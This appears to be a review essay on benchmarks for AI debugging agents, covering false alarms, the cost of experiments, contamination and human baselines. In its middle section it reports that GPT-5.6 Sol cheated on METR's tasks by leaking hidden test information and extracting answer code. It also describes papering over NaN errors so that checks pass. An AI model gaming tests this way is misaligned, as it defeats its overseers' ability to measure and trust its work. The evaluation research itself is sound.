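| Dong, scientific code, one reading | 6 | 196 | 3% |
| Ulesov and colleagues, no list of flaws | 7 | 928 | 1% |
| Ulesov and colleagues, list of flaws | 10 | 206 | 5% |
| Ulesov and colleagues, list and mention of sound programs | 10 | 0 to 73 | 12% to 100% |

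The range in the last row comes from the small sample. There were no false alarms in 48 sound programs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 7.4%, or 73 false alarms in 990 files. The rates could also be quite different on large training programs, which none of these tests used.

The best-known false-alarm rate for machine-learning code looks much lower but measures something narrower. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had agents read the code behind published machine-learning papers, without running it, and list problems that would stop someone from reproducing the results. The false-alarm rate was between 1.4% and 3.5%, but the researchers counted a false alarm only when an agent reported a particular problem that the developers had already fixed.

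They also examined 89 findings that ranked first in an agent's list but did not match the one problem that users had reported. All 89 had some concrete supporting evidence. Most concerned documentation, missing files or software versions, and only three a mismatch between the paper's procedure and the code. The agents were worse at finding wrong numbers that raise no error, which often show up only when someone runs the program.

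Whether an alarm counts as false also depends on the answer key. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had agents search 20 ordinary software projects for bugs and compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched. However, a panel of language models judged about 85% of the findings it examined to be real bugs, and a person who graded a sample mostly agreed. Dong similarly found that some alarms on supposedly clean items pointed to real defects in the test material.

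Even a real bug may not be the cause of the problem someone is diagnosing. GPT-5.6 Sol reported 8,285 findings in PROBE's 20 projects, or about 414 per project. Someone trying to explain a two-point drop in accuracy needs to find the bug that caused it. Checking the other findings delays the diagnosis, even if the bugs they describe deserve fixing.

A second reviewer could remove many of the false alarms. In the invented example, one with the same error rates would confirm about six of the eight correct alarms and only two or three of the 50 false ones, so about 72% of the remaining alarms would be right. This calculation assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes. Paina and colleagues found that different models report similar kinds of bugs, so a second language model would probably help less than this.

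Two studies of general code review also found many unwanted reports. In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), 7% to 16% of the comments from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, matched a known problem, compared with 25% to 38% for a system designed to filter out weak comments. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), the older GPT-4o rejected more correct programs as the prompts became more elaborate. Longer instructions therefore don't reliably fix this, even though adding the right sentence to the prompt helped DeepSeek.

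### Choosing experiments when each one is expensive

Most of the tests use programs that run quickly, so an agent can try many ideas. Training runs can use far more compute. Wen and colleagues recommend up to 16 machines with eight GPUs each for one of the models they checked. Sixteen such machines use 3,072 GPU-hours a day. They also cite a study of another company's platform, where diagnosing a serious training failure took 34.7 hours on average.

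A skilled debugger tries to make the problem smaller before testing explanations. In one of Amazon's cases, a run on eight machines ran out of memory and stopped. Logs showed that GPUs in one part of the run had each requested hundreds of gigabytes at once. The agent used longer texts to reproduce the failure on a single machine in about three minutes, which ruled out communication between machines as the cause. It then read the code and found an operation whose memory use grew much faster than the length of the text. A formula for that memory use matched all 16 logged requests exactly.

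This work doesn't show how well an agent would diagnose such failures alone, because the system supplied the checks and the rules for judging them, and a human reviewer approved the agent's plans and confirmed each problem. Running out of memory also produces an error, which signaled that something was wrong and let the agent check whether it had reproduced the failure.

TasteVal measures the choice of experiments more directly. The tested model designs the experiments, and a separate coding agent runs them. The problems include choosing training data and improving a model's resistance to hostile prompts, and each attempt can use 40 hours on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

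The main measure is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = (computing the expert needed to reach a score) ÷ (computing the model needed to reach the same score)

If the expert needs 20 GPU-hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, while GPT-4's, in 2023, was 0.03. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled more slowly, about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

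A model that picks useful experiments in research will probably pick better ones in debugging too. However, the goal in TasteVal is a higher score, which a model can reach without explaining why its method works. Each TasteVal problem also has a fast and accurate measure of progress, and there is usually no such measure when looking for a silent bug.

Jaffe and Sherburn removed that measure from four of the problems. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts had worked with the measure, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people who also lacked it.

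In TasteVal, the tested model never sees the code, so the benchmark is decent evidence of how well models plan experiments but not of how well they find faults in a program. If the coding agent introduces a silent bug, the tested model may conclude that a good idea does not work.

The records also show that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, a weakness that would matter in debugging. The best human experts began by measuring how much identical runs differed and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the humans typically changed one thing at a time.

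Suppose identical runs typically vary by 0.3 points (one standard deviation) and a correct repair adds 0.4. The difference between one run before the repair and one run after it has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42, so chance could easily hide the gain or produce one as large without a repair. Averaging five runs of each version reduces the standard deviation to about 0.19, which makes the gain reasonably clear, but this takes ten days of computing if each run takes a day. Comparing intermediate results, as Ekka and Amazon's checks do, can avoid much of this computing, because a single step is often enough to expose the fault.

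### Scores that improve while the fault remains

A grader usually checks the effect of a repair, not the reason for it. If a training program produces NaN losses, for example, someone could replace every NaN with zero. The run would finish and pass a test that checks only for NaN, but the faulty calculation would remain.

A more deliberate version of this problem affected an evaluation by METR (2026) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that each take a person between a few minutes and a day.

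Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's result depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
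|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting the attempts as failures could understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

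These were general software tasks, but debugging tests can have the same problem, because the corrected program may still be in the project's history or on the internet. Paina and colleagues removed the history and cut off internet access for this reason, as did Li, Wei and colleagues.

Cheating also depends on the test, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect it. In TasteVal, an automated auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the four newest models it covered, which Jaffe and Sherburn credit partly to careful prompts and task design. Given Sol's record, someone should read the run logs before trusting a high score, but that record doesn't make its results suspect on every debugging test.

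Asking for an explanation makes cheating harder and reveals when a model reached a correct answer through bad reasoning. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that diagnose failures in online services made of many connected programs. In one failed case, the agent reached the faulty program but never inspected its measurements, then went back to the program with the visible symptom and blamed that one.

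Lu and colleagues also cite a separate benchmark in which agents correctly named a faulty program 76.0% of the time but traced a verified path from the fault to the symptom only 61.5% of the time. The location alone may be enough to repair the fault, but a researcher needs the whole path to know whether last month's results are still valid.

Scores can also fail to reflect good work. In *Bench the Weights*, agents undid correct repairs because the score had not yet improved. Grading only the final network would give them no credit for those diagnoses.

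### Code that models may have seen in training

When a benchmark uses public code, a model may have seen the bug, its discussion and its fix in training. This could affect the Stack Overflow faults, Kaggle competitions and serving errors in earlier sections. Injecting a new fault into public code only partly solves the problem, because a model that has memorized the original can spot the changed line without understanding what the change does. It can't do this with a company's private training program or a project written last week.

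Some evidence suggests that memory is not the main reason for good scores. Li, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 identified at least a related problem for 57.4% of the reported problems in papers from the main 2022 NeurIPS conference and 58.1% of those in ICLR 2026 papers. Most of the ICLR 2026 code became public only after the model's training data ended. If memory had contributed much, the model should have done clearly better on the older papers.

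PROBE suggests that having seen the fixes is not enough to find bugs either. Its answer key consists of public fixes from January 2025 to July 2026, some of which the newer models had probably seen. Even so, the highest share of bugs found was 20.8%. The researchers reached that figure only by dividing each project into small groups of files. An agent asked to search a whole project at once found less than 1%.

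OpenAI and the makers of TasteVal keep their benchmark problems private, which largely prevents this kind of exposure but also stops outsiders from checking the answer key for errors. This is a considerable disadvantage, given how many errors auditors have found in public collections.

### Few comparisons with people

A score of 50% on a debugging test could be excellent or poor, depending on how people do on the same test. Among the tests in the first table that start from an existing fault, only METR's corrupted embeddings seem to have human results from comparable conditions. The developers who tried RepGen's scripts reproduced bugs but did not have to diagnose them. Ulesov and colleagues prepared 16 programs for people to review but did not complete the comparison.

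Human comparisons are expensive, but cost does not fully explain why large companies lack them. In TasteVal, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including pay at $119 an hour, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. At the same hourly rate, having one engineer new to the code spend eight hours on each of OpenAI's 41 research bugs would cost about $39,000, which is little for a company that trains frontier models.

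The human baseline also affects the result. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best of at least two expert attempts on each problem, and each expert first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject. Opus 5.5 would have looked better against an average attempt. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, so the comparison does not show how much a model would help an engineer who already uses one.

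### The case for injected faults and short budgets

Benchmark makers have good reasons for these simplifications. The biggest advantage of injecting a fault is that the answer is known. Li, Cai and colleagues first built the correct repair for every type of fault in their vision models, so they knew a repair existed when the agent failed. All but one of these repairs restored nearly the whole score. They could also control the severity of many faults, usually by choosing the smallest change that lowered the score by 15%.

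Answers for real faults are much less certain. Paina and colleagues checked 100 of PROBE's bugs by hand and rejected 12. A language model had rejected 17 of the same 100, but only six bugs were in both sets. The problems were worse in older deep-learning collections, where the audit found that only 15.4% of the supposedly real faults met all its criteria.

Collecting bugs from user reports takes less work than injecting them. Li, Wei and colleagues collected 7,553 reports, far more than the number of bugs anyone could inject and check by hand. But users may report only the first problem they meet, or blame the code for their own mistake.

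Injected faults are also useful outside benchmarks. For some of Amazon's checks, the system plants a fault in a copy of the data and accepts the check's result only if the check detects it. This directly tests whether the check works, which would be impossible with real faults that nobody has found yet.

Limiting the computing used in each attempt makes it practical to repeat a test. TasteVal ran 20 models six times on each of its problems, or about 960 attempts. At 40 GPU-hours per attempt and $2.50 per GPU-hour, the computing could cost up to about $96,000. If every attempt used 128 GPUs for a day, the same design would cost about $7.4 million. A laboratory that could afford only a few such attempts would learn little about how much results vary.

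A benchmark can have known answers without telling the model that a fault exists. Anyone who injects a fault already has the sound version of the program and can add it to the test with little extra work. Ulesov and colleagues used 48 such pairs to compare three models. When the prompt mentioned that sound programs were common, all three models caught every faulty program, but DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged none of the sound ones, while GPT-4.1 mini flagged 17% and GPT-4o mini flagged 79%.
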